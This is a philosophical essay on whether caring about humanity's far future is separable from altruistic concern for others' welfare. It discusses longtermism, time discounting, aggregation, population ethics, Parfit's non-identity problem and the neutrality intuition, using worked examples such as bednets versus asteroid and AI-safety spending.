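# Whether concern for the long-term future is separable from concern for others' welfare

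## What the two concerns are and what it means to separate them

An aid worker spends her career getting insecticide-treated nets to families in malarial regions. She will never meet most of these families, and she does the work because she wants their children to live. She does not care whether human beings will exist in 10,000 years. A scholar cares about that a great deal. He wants mathematics, libraries and the novel to outlast him by as many centuries as possible, and the thought of civilization ending upsets him more than the thought of his own death. He gives nothing to strangers and soon loses interest in news of a famine.

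Both people are easy enough to imagine, but much philosophy treats the scholar's concern as an extension of the aid worker's. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, describes much of the recent literature as broadly utilitarian, with beneficence (the wish to do people good) as the main reason to care about later generations. He thinks some of our strongest reasons don't come from beneficence. The dispute bears on why anyone should want to prevent human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, and on who has a reason to prevent it. It is hard to follow without definitions, because "altruism", "the future" and "separable" each have several meanings.

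### Concern for others' welfare

Altruism here means caring how well other individuals' lives go, for their own sake. The phrase "for their own sake" follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, which defines an altruistic act by its motive, to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Altruism does not require self-sacrifice. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat acts from pure altruism and loses nothing. The motive does not have to be pure, either. A driver who slows down near children partly for their sake and partly to avoid legal trouble is also acting altruistically.

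Much admirable behaviour falls outside the definition. Someone who returns a book on Friday because he promised to is acting morally, but not for the lender's sake. The encyclopedia's example of a devotee of James Joyce's *Ulysses* is more useful here. He thinks the novel is one of the great achievements of the human mind, and he wants every generation to contain people with the skill to read it. He cares about the book and may not care at all whether reading it makes anyone's life go better. If he does not, his devotion is not altruistic. Philosophers distinguish perfectionist value, which is a matter of excellence, from prudential value, which is a matter of what is good for a person. The scholar has the same kind of concern as the *Ulysses* reader, but for more things.

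We often can't tell from behaviour alone which motive someone has. A teacher who passes on a love of Joyce because she believes it will enrich her pupils' lives is an altruist, but her lessons might look exactly like his.

The definition refers to "individuals" rather than "people" because concern for welfare can extend to animals. Most of us are altruistic towards somebody, usually family and friends, so from here on "altruist" means someone whose concern extends to strangers.

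Psychological egoism holds that nobody is an altruist, even toward family, because every desire is ultimately a desire for one's own satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a parent who sets money aside so that his young children will prosper long after he has died. He will not be there to enjoy the result and cannot even know whether the plan will work. He wants their prosperity, not his own satisfaction. If this reply is right, people can want things for others, and they can also want things to happen after their own deaths.

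### Concern for the long-term future

The parent is looking a few decades ahead, whereas concern for the long-term future means caring what happens centuries or more from now, for whatever reason. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define the "far future" as starting surprisingly long after the decision, for example a hundred years. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast the usual appeals to think long-term about climate or poverty, which cover decades or perhaps a century, with the idea that effects thousands or even millions of years away might determine what we ought to do now.

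The phrase "for whatever reason" is deliberately broad. One person may care about the year 5000 because there will be people then who can suffer, another because she wants her religion to endure, and a third because he would like to be remembered. All three are concerned about the long-term future, but only the first is concerned out of altruism.

Longtermism is the narrower view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the dominant one. Greaves and MacAskill state the strong version more exactly and restrict it to the most important decisions people face today. They claim that in those decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and most of the good it does lies in the far future. This thesis concerns how good the options are. They also defend a thesis about what we ought to do, since a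 moral theory might allow people to choose an option that isn't the best.

So longtermism is one demanding form of concern for the long-term future. The scholar need not hold it, since he may regard his hopes for civilization as a personal passion that places no duty on anybody. People usually argue for longtermism from altruism: future people's lives matter as ours do, there could be an enormous number of them, and we can affect how things go for them. But the definition doesn't mention welfare, and somebody could arrive at the same priority from a concern for civilization like the scholar's.

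The usual argument relies on an assumption about pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. A person who discounts at 1 per cent a year for this reason gives a benefit a thousand years from now about one twenty-thousandth of the weight she gives the same benefit today. She could be generous to every stranger alive and still have almost no concern for the far future, which is one way to arrive at the aid worker's position.

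### Wanting future lives to go well and wanting there to be future lives

Suppose a government buries nuclear waste in very stable rock so that it will not poison anyone in the year 7000. If people are alive then, this precaution makes their lives better. Now suppose the government also pays for a telescope to find asteroids large enough to end the human species. The telescope protects people alive today and, unlike burying the waste, makes it more likely that anyone will be alive in 7000.

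A person can want any future people to live well without having a view on whether there should be future people. Extinction would not frustrate her wish, because an empty world contains nobody who lives badly. Someone who wanted only that people exist would be satisfied even if the population were large and miserable. Most people who care about the future probably want some of each, but the arguments for the two concerns differ a good deal.

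The term "existential risk" covers both sides of the distinction because it includes human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a totalitarian world government that never falls. Extinction would prevent future lives, while a permanent tyranny could leave just as many people in existence but ruin their lives.

Extinction is the harder case because it involves possible people, meaning people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. There are two conflicting families of views about them.

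On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity ended, the people who were never born as a result would not be worse off, so on this view their absence would not make the outcome worse.

An impersonal view holds that an outcome can be better because it contains more welfare, even if no one who would exist anyway is better off. Total utilitarianism, the best-known example, ranks outcomes by their total welfare, so it counts the absence of billions of happy lives as a loss.

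The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the person-affecting idea to Derek Parfit's formula that "what is bad must be bad for someone", and to Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In the narrow form used in debates about the timing of AI, only people alive now count. Looser forms also give weight to future people who will exist whatever we choose. Those people are hard to identify, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children.

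Greaves and MacAskill concede that this disagreement matters to their case. Preventing extinction may be better than the best near-term spending only for those who accept a contested view about the value of adding people. The case for improving the lives of a future population that will be large anyway does not depend on that view in the same way, though the strictest person-affecting views count against this case too.

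### Four senses of "separable"

Concern for others' welfare and concern for the long-term future are separable if someone can have one without the other. They might be separable in four respects: coherence, justification, psychology and action. This division is the reference's own and not a standard one.

The two concerns are separable in coherence if a person can hold one without the other and not contradict herself. If the aid worker believes only that the children in front of her matter, she can be indifferent to people living in the year 12,000 without contradiction. But if she also believes that everyone's welfare matters equally, whenever they live, her indifference needs a further belief to support it, perhaps that nothing she does could make a difference so far off.

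The two concerns are separable in justification if the case for caring about the future does not rest on the case for caring about others' welfare. Scheffler offers what he calls attachment-based reasons, which come from what a person already loves or values and do not depend on beneficence. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, describes three reactions people might have to the news that humanity is about to end. They might grieve for the well-being that will never occur, grieve for the loss of everything they love, or protest that the story cannot stop here because it is not finished. Only the first is about the welfare of future people. Knutzen takes the third from Jonathan Bennett, who denied that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them but still took what he called a "pro-humanity stand". Bennett regarded his stand as a personal preference and did not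 expect it to bind anyone else, so it is a further question whether his reaction gives other people a reason. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws a similar contrast between philosophers who value survival for the number of flourishing lives it would allow and those who think humanity is itself a valuable thing that we should conserve. The second group usually has in mind final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake and not for what it brings about.

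In psychology, the two concerns are separable if they vary independently, so that knowing how much someone cares about strangers does not help predict how much they care about the distant future. Surveys can test this, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023), in *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, studied moral regard across social and temporal distance. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) later found that roughly 20 per cent of their participants showed impartial beneficence across generations, and that these people also tended to endorse altruism. This is some evidence of a link, but it is not decisive, because beneficence towards future people is already a concern for welfare, and a measure of it might miss a person like the scholar.

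Finally, the two concerns are separable in action if they recommend different things. Greaves and MacAskill supply figures for a choice of this kind. A life saved with bednets costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives in the near future. They estimate what the same $100 would do if it went towards finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and the answer depends almost entirely on how many people the future would otherwise hold:

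| Expected number of future beings | Additional future lives per $100 on asteroid detection | Lives saved now per $100 on bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

On the two larger estimates, someone who counts every future life equally would fund the telescope, while the aid worker would buy nets. On the smallest, both would buy nets. Whether the two concerns lead to different choices can therefore depend on the estimates and the available options, but whether someone can coherently hold one concern without the other does not. Preparing for pandemics protects people alive now and also lowers the risk of extinction, so it could appeal to both donors.

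The two concerns may be separable in one sense but not in another. For example, someone might hold them for unrelated reasons, yet find that they lead her to the same decision every time.

### Four positions

Crossing altruism with concern for the long-term future gives four kinds of person.

| | Cares about the long-term future | Does not care about the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | A longtermist who works to prevent extinction so that later generations can live, and live well | The aid worker, who wants to save children from malaria and is indifferent to the year 12,000 |
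| **Not an altruist** | The scholar, or the *Ulysses* reader who wants the novel to have good readers for ever | An egoist who plans carefully for his own lifetime and for nothing after it |

The egoist in the table has no altruistic motives, not even weak ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who never does anything unless it is best for him, but who might still be glad, and partly motivated, when what suits him also helps somebody else. Such a man has weak altruistic motives, although it would be odd to call him an altruistic person.

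The table sorts people by which concerns they have, not by why they have them, so the people in the top left-hand cell can have both concerns for different reasons. The cell contains the longtermist who cares about the far future because she cares about people and thinks it doesn't matter when they are born. It would also contain the aid worker if she took up Joyce in her retirement and began to hope that someone would still be reading him in 10,000 years, though her hope for the novel would have nothing to do with her work on malaria.

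## From concern for others to concern for the far future

The aid worker already helps children she will never meet. A longtermist might tell her that a child born in the year 12,000 is one more stranger, and that she has no good reason to leave that child out. The argument has four premises:

1. A person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives.
2. The future may hold vastly more people than the present.
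3. We can predictably affect whether those people exist, or how well they live.
4. Benefits to different people add up, so a small chance of helping a huge number can outweigh the certainty of helping a few.

If all four premises are true, the best use of her money will usually be whatever does most for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend this conclusion but accept that it doesn't by itself give anyone a duty. They therefore add that when the stakes are very high, and the best option involves no serious wrong and only a modest sacrifice, we ought to choose something close to the best. They compare this to wartime, when people lose their ordinary freedom to buy luxuries or live with their families. The aid worker would have trouble resisting this step, because she has already given her career to strangers and switching from nets to telescopes would require little further sacrifice.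 If she wants to keep supporting nets, she has to reject one of the four premises.

### The arithmetic

The first premise is the moral core of the argument. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, states it as the claim that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. Most altruists already believe this about where an event happens.

The second premise is empirical. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted that long, with ten billion lives per century, there would be 10¹⁴ people. If humans settled the solar system or the galaxy, there could be far more. The argument doesn't require this to be likely, because it uses the expected number of people, which is each possible number multiplied by its probability, then summed. A 50 per cent chance that humanity ends tomorrow only halves the expected number. A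 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years adds 10¹⁶ people, a hundred times the figure based on mammal species.

By the standards of this literature 10¹⁶ is cautious, since Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by 0.00001 per cent, or one chance in ten million:

10⁻⁷ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁹

That is a billion expected lives, about one for every eight people now alive, although the project has only a one in ten million chance of making any difference. The calculation also assumes that adding happy people to the world is good, which many altruists deny. But in a future of the same size, a project that made everybody's life 0.00001 per cent better would produce the same total without that assumption.

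The third premise looks the weakest at first, because the effects of our actions may fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and agree that it holds for some decisions. In response, they look for states of the world that tend to last once reached. Extinction is one, since humanity won't evolve again. Humanity's survival is another, if estimates of our species' likely lifespan are right. An action that makes the better state slightly more probable has an effect that doesn't fade.

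Greaves and MacAskill's figures for particular projects give their case less support than the billion suggests. They estimate that $100 spent on preparing for pandemics adds 200 million future lives on their main estimate of the future population, 200 on their low one (10¹⁸) and 0.02 on their most restricted one (10¹⁴). Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, which is slightly better than pandemic preparation on the restricted estimate. Of the projects that could still use the money, only work on the safety of advanced AI beats bednets on all three estimates, adding 100 lives per $100 even on the restricted one. That figure assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for estimates of this kind. So if the future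 population is only 10¹⁴, their case depends on the example with the least evidence behind it.

### Discounting for time alone

The quickest way out is pure time preference. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of discounting, which economists combine in a formula due to Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which we discount future consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If our descendants are richer than us, a pound will do less for them, and an altruist can accept discounting for that reason. Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, gives less weight to their welfare itself. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* contrasts two climate economists. William Nordhaus sets δ at 1.5 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern sets it at 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the chance each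 year that humanity dies out, which isn't really time preference.

Small differences in δ matter a great deal. With a steady population, the weights on all future years add up to roughly 1/δ, so at 1 per cent an endless future counts for no more than a hundred years at full weight. Applying this to the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ people, spread evenly over a million years, gives the following:

| Pure time preference per year | Future lives, after discounting | Lives per $100 on AI safety | Lives per $100 on bednets |
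|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.025 |
| 0.01% | 10¹² | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.025 |

With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the aid worker can justify returning to her work on bed nets, even in the one of the three examples that most favours longtermism. Larger estimates of the future population don't help the longtermist much, because most of the additional people would live so late that their welfare would be heavily discounted. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a zero discount rate is close to essential to their argument.

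Most moral philosophers, including critics of utilitarianism such as John Rawls, think the rate at which we discount welfare for time alone should be zero. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener imagines that at midnight the whole universe will freeze for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present for "tomorrow" as you would without the freeze. If time alone weakened our reasons, you would have much less. Riedener also calculates that with a discount of only 0.01 per cent a year, our interests would count for more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people alive in a million years. On that weighting, a stubbed toe today outweighs the torture of 10¹⁶ people a million years from now.

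Lloyd (2021) is one of the few philosophers who defend discounting for time alone. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years, and she can stop only one of them. Many of the people Lloyd has asked would stop the earlier one.

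Lloyd also finds some support in a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in a hundred years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. But 64 per cent of Frederick's respondents called a death from pollution in a hundred years and a death next year "equally bad". Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad while our duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger. That may be right, but Frederick worried that respondents doubted whether the later lives would be saved. Such doubt would produce the 324 figure even if respondents had no time preference.

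In any case, Lloyd's version isn't enough to defend the aid worker's position. He thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight we give to later people levels off above zero. If it levelled off at one thousandth, the billion expected lives would still count as a million, and she would have to explain her lack of concern for them. A constant rate defeats nearly all welfare-based concern for the far future, but it faces the stubbed-toe objection.

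### Partiality towards people close to us

Caring more about your own children than about other people's is compatible with altruism. Mogensen uses this to answer the common argument against discounting that a person's date of birth cannot lower her moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anybody else, without thinking she has a higher moral status. Perhaps, then, we may care less about later generations because they are more distant relatives, which Mogensen calls "discounting for kinship". He applies this to humanity as a whole, since the people alive today are closely related to the next generation and less so to each one after it.

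Derek Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. He thought that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, and that kinship could not justify a discount rate that never changes. Mogensen answers the first objection with the trolley problem, in which you can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Your reasons against diverting it are surely much stronger if the one is your own child.

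Parfit's point about the rate is a stronger objection here. Kinship weakens over the generations, but it can't fall below zero. Riedener points out that even your remotest descendant will be no less related to you than a stranger is today, and we owe strangers quite a lot. If we could help a quadrillion living strangers, doing so would take priority over almost anything else. He thinks the same goes for gratitude, friendship and compensation for past wrongs. All of these can justify giving some people more than we give strangers, but they can't justify giving future people less than that.

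This reply is especially awkward for the aid worker, who isn't related to the families who sleep under her nets. If she helps them without being related to them, she can't cite a lack of kinship as a reason not to help people in the year 12,000. Partiality explains why she might spend more on her own daughter than on any stranger, but it gives her no reason to prefer some strangers to others. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that any plausible degree of partiality would discount the future enough to undermine their case.

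### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about *strangers* alive today. He assumes that a good life consists partly of particular goods, such as friendship and achievement, and not only of pleasure or satisfied desires. He also assumes that life in the very distant future, a hundred thousand or a million years from now, will be so unlike ours that we can't say what its goods will be. For example, people might sense magnetic fields and go to "schmusic" concerts, where performers move magnets around the audience in patterns.

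He then describes Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She lectures and runs retreats, but she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. She took up Zen through a former partner, and her real love is modern dance. Her life seems inauthentic because she organises it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks that someone who works for the sake of people in a million years is in an even worse position than Leah, who at least knows what Zen is. A donor to Oxfam doesn't know whom she will help, but she has a good idea of what makes their lives go well. The longtermist can only want future lives to contain whatever will make them good.

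Riedener's argument about meaning uses another pair of characters, Egan and Djamila. Egan donates sperm to a clinic. Djamila has a daughter, Imani, from the donation and raises her alone, supporting her accordion playing and helping her through troubles with friends. Fifty years later, Egan meets Imani and says that her happy life gives as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's. He is wrong, and Riedener thinks this is because Imani's life expresses Djamila's character and choices but hardly expresses Egan's. We are related to people a million years from now as Egan is to Imani, only much more remotely. If we have reason to live authentic and meaningful lives, we have more reason to help people now.

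One objection is that this is self-indulgent, since altruism is about other people and not about how meaningful the altruist's life is. Riedener answers with the example of Kaya, a politician who knows from experience what a poor education does to people and devotes herself to schools in Eritrea. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her salary to improve Chinese factory farms. She stays because of her commitment to Eritreans, not out of concern for her own integrity. That seems a fair answer when the difference in benefit is small.

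The argument about authenticity is less convincing for harms. We may have no idea what people will enjoy in a million years, but we know pretty well why it would be bad if our buried waste gave them radiation sickness. It is also unclear that failing to appreciate a good weakens the reason to provide it. A deaf donor who pays for a children's orchestra can't appreciate the music, but her gift looks like a very pure case of altruism. Riedener could reply that the donor understands the children's pleasure and friendships, and that we might not understand even this much about our remote descendants.

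The size of the numbers is a more serious difficulty for Riedener. Even if a present stranger counts for a hundred thousand times as much as a future person, the billion expected lives still count for as much as ten thousand present ones. Riedener acknowledges this and says that sometimes, though not always, *no* number of far-future people should outweigh the people around us. He thinks a life spent entirely on the far future would be alienated, but that a good deal of work for the far future would not make a life inauthentic, and that we should be doing much more of it than we do. He is therefore objecting only to strong longtermism, and even that objection requires a limit on how far benefits add up across people.

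### Adding small chances across many people

Some altruists reject this kind of adding up on principle. They would save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches, because nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as the dying person's. In the calculation above, each of 10¹⁶ people gets one chance in ten million of a life. At $4,000 per life saved, $4 worth of netting gives a child about one chance in a thousand of being saved. If we compare people one at a time, the child has a much stronger claim than any one future person, however many future people there are.

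A complete ban on adding up people's claims is hard to accept, because it leaves us no reason to save five people from drowning instead of one. Partial aggregation is more moderate and lets us add up claims only if each is large enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side (Longterm Wiki lists a 2025 paper by Curran on this view). *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of views of both kinds. According to the paper, the conflict is so deep that longtermists would do better to attack these views than to adjust their own.

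Greaves and MacAskill argue against views that refuse to add up small benefits to different people. A British man who enlisted in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other particular person's prospects, and neither does someone who votes or cuts her carbon emissions. Yet people clearly ought to act in at least some of these cases, and the natural explanation is that tiny benefits to millions of people add up. Greaves and MacAskill also report a good reply from an anonymous referee, that none of these people has to give up the chance to save many identified lives, whereas an aid worker might. But even if the aid worker refuses to add up small benefits, future people still have claims on her. If a waste dump were certain to poison a village in the year 7000, each villager would have as strong a complaint as anyone alive today.

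A separate worry is about tiny probabilities, and it applies whoever gets the benefit. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Their best reply comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who consider a long series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a far bigger prize. If you prefer the sure thing to the last gamble, then somewhere in the series you must refuse a prize as large as you like because it is very slightly less likely, which seems unreasonable too.

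The worry also depends on who is acting. Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion could avert a catastrophe with a probability of at least one in 100,000. People wear cycle helmets to guard against much smaller risks, so a government that spent the money would hardly be fanatical. A donor with $10,000 might have only a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. The aid worker could reasonably ignore such small chances in her own giving and still vote for a government that took them seriously.

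An altruist might also deny that the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it. Average utilitarians rank worlds by average welfare, so for them a huge future population might add very little. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with ten billion existing people, all at welfare level 1. We can either raise them all to level 2 or create some number of new people at level 1.5. A total utilitarian will prefer creating the new people if there are enough of them, but an average utilitarian never will, because the average would stay below 1.5.

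The comparison changes once we count everyone else who exists whatever we do, including past people and animals. Tarsney and Thomas call them the background population. Suppose there are a quadrillion of them, with an average welfare of zero, and that we could create a trillion new people:

| | Average if we raise existing people to 2 | Average if we create a trillion people at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
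| No background population | 2 | 1.495 |
| A quadrillion others at an average of 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0015 |

With the background included, the average utilitarian agrees with the total utilitarian, and by a wide margin. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens generally. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank options the same way as a theory that sums value across people, counting each new person as a gain if she is better off than the background average. They prove similar results for several egalitarian theories.

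The numbers in the table are invented, but a large background is plausible, since trillions of vertebrates are alive at any one time. How large the background must be for the result to hold depends on the options being compared, and if past animals lived better on average than future people will, average utilitarianism implies that creating those people would make things worse. It is also odd that the case for preventing extinction should depend on how well prehistoric animals lived. But this oddity comes from average utilitarianism itself, and an altruist who adopts the theory to avoid longtermism will probably have to accept both the oddity and longtermism.

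### Doubts about foresight

The aid worker might accept all the moral premises but object that nobody has any idea what will help people in 10,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of promoting science and might have tried to spread Christianity, by force if necessary. Our own ideas about the far future could one day look just as misguided.

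Some of this doubt is harmless. A trip to the shops can change which people exist centuries from now by altering who meets whom, but we have no more reason to expect the change to be good than bad, so in practice the possibilities cancel out. A project to prevent pandemics is different because it has an intended effect, and it would be very pessimistic to think it as likely to cause pandemics as to prevent them. Greaves and MacAskill add that longtermists can pay for research, or save their money until they know more. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 to Boston in 1790, most of it for use after a hundred years and the rest after two hundred. By 1990 the fund had grown to almost $5 million.

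The medieval example still weakens these replies somewhat, since a crusader also had an intended effect in mind. We can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of, but we can't say which way they should move our estimates because we don't know what they are. Greaves and MacAskill count cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the tiny probabilities.

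Recent work also makes it less clear which projects help most. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which they summarise in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden compare human extinction with a disaster that kills a tenth of the population. If the population recovers, far fewer than a tenth of all future lives are lost, and extinction is much worse even relative to the number of people killed. If the population never recovers, a tenth of all future lives are lost, which out of 10¹⁶ would be 10¹⁵. Preventing the smaller disaster is then as valuable, relative to the number of people it would kill, as preventing extinction. They examined three models of population growth and found that none guaranteed recovery from every kind of disaster. This should interest the aid worker, who already wants to prevent disasters that kill a tenth of the people alive.

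Toby Ord, whose chapter also appears in Tremlett's thread, doubts that speeding up progress can compete with reducing existential risk. If everything good happens a year earlier, the gain doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, and if humanity also ends a year earlier, the change does harm.

If the aid worker is right that we know nothing at all about our long-run effects, concern for the far future can't guide what she does, whether it comes from altruism or anything else. She could still care about people in the year 12,000, as someone can care about a friend who has vanished without a trace. If our foresight is merely poor, she should shrink the estimates. With one chance in ten million and 10¹⁶ people at stake, the estimate is a billion expected lives, and cutting it by a factor of a thousand still leaves a million.

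Even an altruist who accepts every premise may reach only a modest conclusion. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism for a world that spends very little on its long-term survival. They aren't sure it would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects, because the cheapest ways of reducing the risk would already have been used and the next $100 might do more good if spent on bednets.

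## Whether people who may never exist count as others

The billion expected lives that a small cut in extinction risk could add belong almost entirely to people who would never be born if humanity ended. The aid worker may think this makes a difference, because a child who dies of malaria loses sixty years of life, while nobody loses anything when a couple never conceive a child. In the second case, it isn't obvious that there is anyone for an altruist to care about. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later lives. The aid worker already has a reason to mind the deaths, but it is less clear whether her concern for others extends to people who never exist.

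### Parfit's two wars

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everybody.

According to the biographical entry *Derek Parfit*, everyone agrees that peace is better than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and that such a war is better than one that kills everyone. Most people think the first difference is greater, but Parfit thought the second was much greater.

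In a world of eight billion, a war that kills 99% of people kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. If we count only deaths, most people are right that the difference between peace and this war is greater than the difference between this war and one that kills everyone. The first difference is 99 times as large. Parfit's view that the second is greater depends on what the 80 million survivors and their descendants might do. If they rebuild, and humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, the second difference includes something like 10¹⁴ lives.

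Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because of the happiness that the larger war prevents. Others care little about the sum of happiness but would think the end of science, art and moral progress a terrible loss. The scholar from the first section belongs to the second group. Someone can therefore share Parfit's judgement about the wars without thinking that she should be altruistic towards people who never exist.

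Both wars also involve mass killing, so it is hard to tell what we are reacting to. Parfit's last paper, unfinished when he died in January 2017, opens with a case that removes the killing. Everyone can live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. They all choose this, and human history ends when they die. An altruist who thinks this would be bad can't identify any victims, so she must either count the people who never came to exist or care about something besides welfare.

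### A policy that is worse for nobody

Future people can also be hard to count as victims even once they exist, but not always. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. We can assume that the same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank. He has harmed them, and it hardly matters that they didn't exist when he failed to check it.

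Now suppose that a whole community has to choose between two energy policies. The Safe Policy is expensive. The Risky Policy gives people a higher standard of living for the next two centuries, but it leaves waste that will eventually leak. The community chooses the Risky Policy, with these results:

1. People take different jobs, live in different towns and marry different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway have their children at different times, and so have different children.
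2. After two centuries, everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under the Safe Policy.
3. The waste leaks and kills thousands of them, although their lives up to that point were well worth living.
4. If the community had chosen the Safe Policy, these people would not have lived longer. They would never have lived at all.

The Risky Policy is therefore not worse for any of these people, even those it kills. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It also applies to the villagers in the previous section, who seemed to have a strong complaint against whoever buried the waste that poisoned them. If the decision to bury it changed who was born, the villagers can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off.

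In *Transcript of a talk on the non-identity problem*, Parfit applied this reasoning to what he called Narrow person-affecting principles. They imply that choosing the cheaper policy wouldn't make things go worse and couldn't be wrong. He thought this implication was clearly false, and that this was a decisive reason to reject the principles. He held that the deaths would be just as bad as if the same people would have existed whichever policy was chosen, and called this the No-Difference View. He had hoped everybody would accept it, but admitted that not everybody had.

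The problem also complicates the definition of altruism. An altruist wants other people's lives to go well for their own sake, but it is hard to say for whose sake she would vote for the Safe Policy. She would not be voting for the sake of the people the leak would kill, since they would never exist if the Safe Policy won. The people who would exist instead may be glad of her vote, but they would not have been worse off without it. She could say that she cares how well people live, whoever they turn out to be. That is a natural extension of altruism, but it is no longer a concern to make particular people better off.

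It also supports the longtermist's case less than it might seem to. Whichever energy policy the community chooses, there will be people in two centuries, and the only question is how well they live. An altruist can think it better for a thousand people to live to eighty than for a thousand different people to die at forty, without thinking that a thousand people living to eighty is better than nobody living at all.

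### Making people happy and making happy people

Jan Narveson rejected that further step, writing that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. He thinks it is our most common intuition, and he shares it.

We assume more often than we notice that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Suppose a new crash barrier saves a woman of twenty. She may have children, who may have children of their own, and after a few centuries many people may have lived because of the barrier. Their combined wellbeing will usually be far greater than hers. Yet Broome knew of no economist who had counted the wellbeing of descendants when valuing road safety.

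Broome argues that a shortage of resources in an already crowded world can't explain why we treat new people differently from existing people. If the average new person uses up more than her life is worth, so does the average person already here, and we ought to be pleased when people die, which we aren't.

In Broome's precise version of the intuition, if two worlds are exactly alike except that one has an additional person, neither is better than the other, provided that person's wellbeing falls within a certain range. Most of us would exclude lives full of suffering from that range, and some would also exclude extremely good lives, which they would be glad to add.

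If this is right, extinction would prevent a very large number of lives whose addition would have been neutral. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, points out that many people who are attracted to neutrality also think extinction would be very bad. They may be thinking of the deaths, or of the end of everything they value, in which case the two beliefs don't conflict. But someone who thinks the absence of future lives is part of why extinction is bad has to give up either that belief or neutrality.

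The opposing view is that preventing extinction matters because of the number of flourishing lives the future could contain. Mogensen lists Gregory Kavka among those who hold it. Kavka's essay *The Futurity Problem* appeared in 1978 in a volume about whether we might be morally required to make sacrifices to bring happy people into the world, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Gregory Kavka “The Futurity Problem”*. An aid worker is glad when a child survives, because the child will probably have decades of a life worth having. If those decades are worth so much, it is odd to treat them as worth nothing in the life of someone who would not otherwise have existed.

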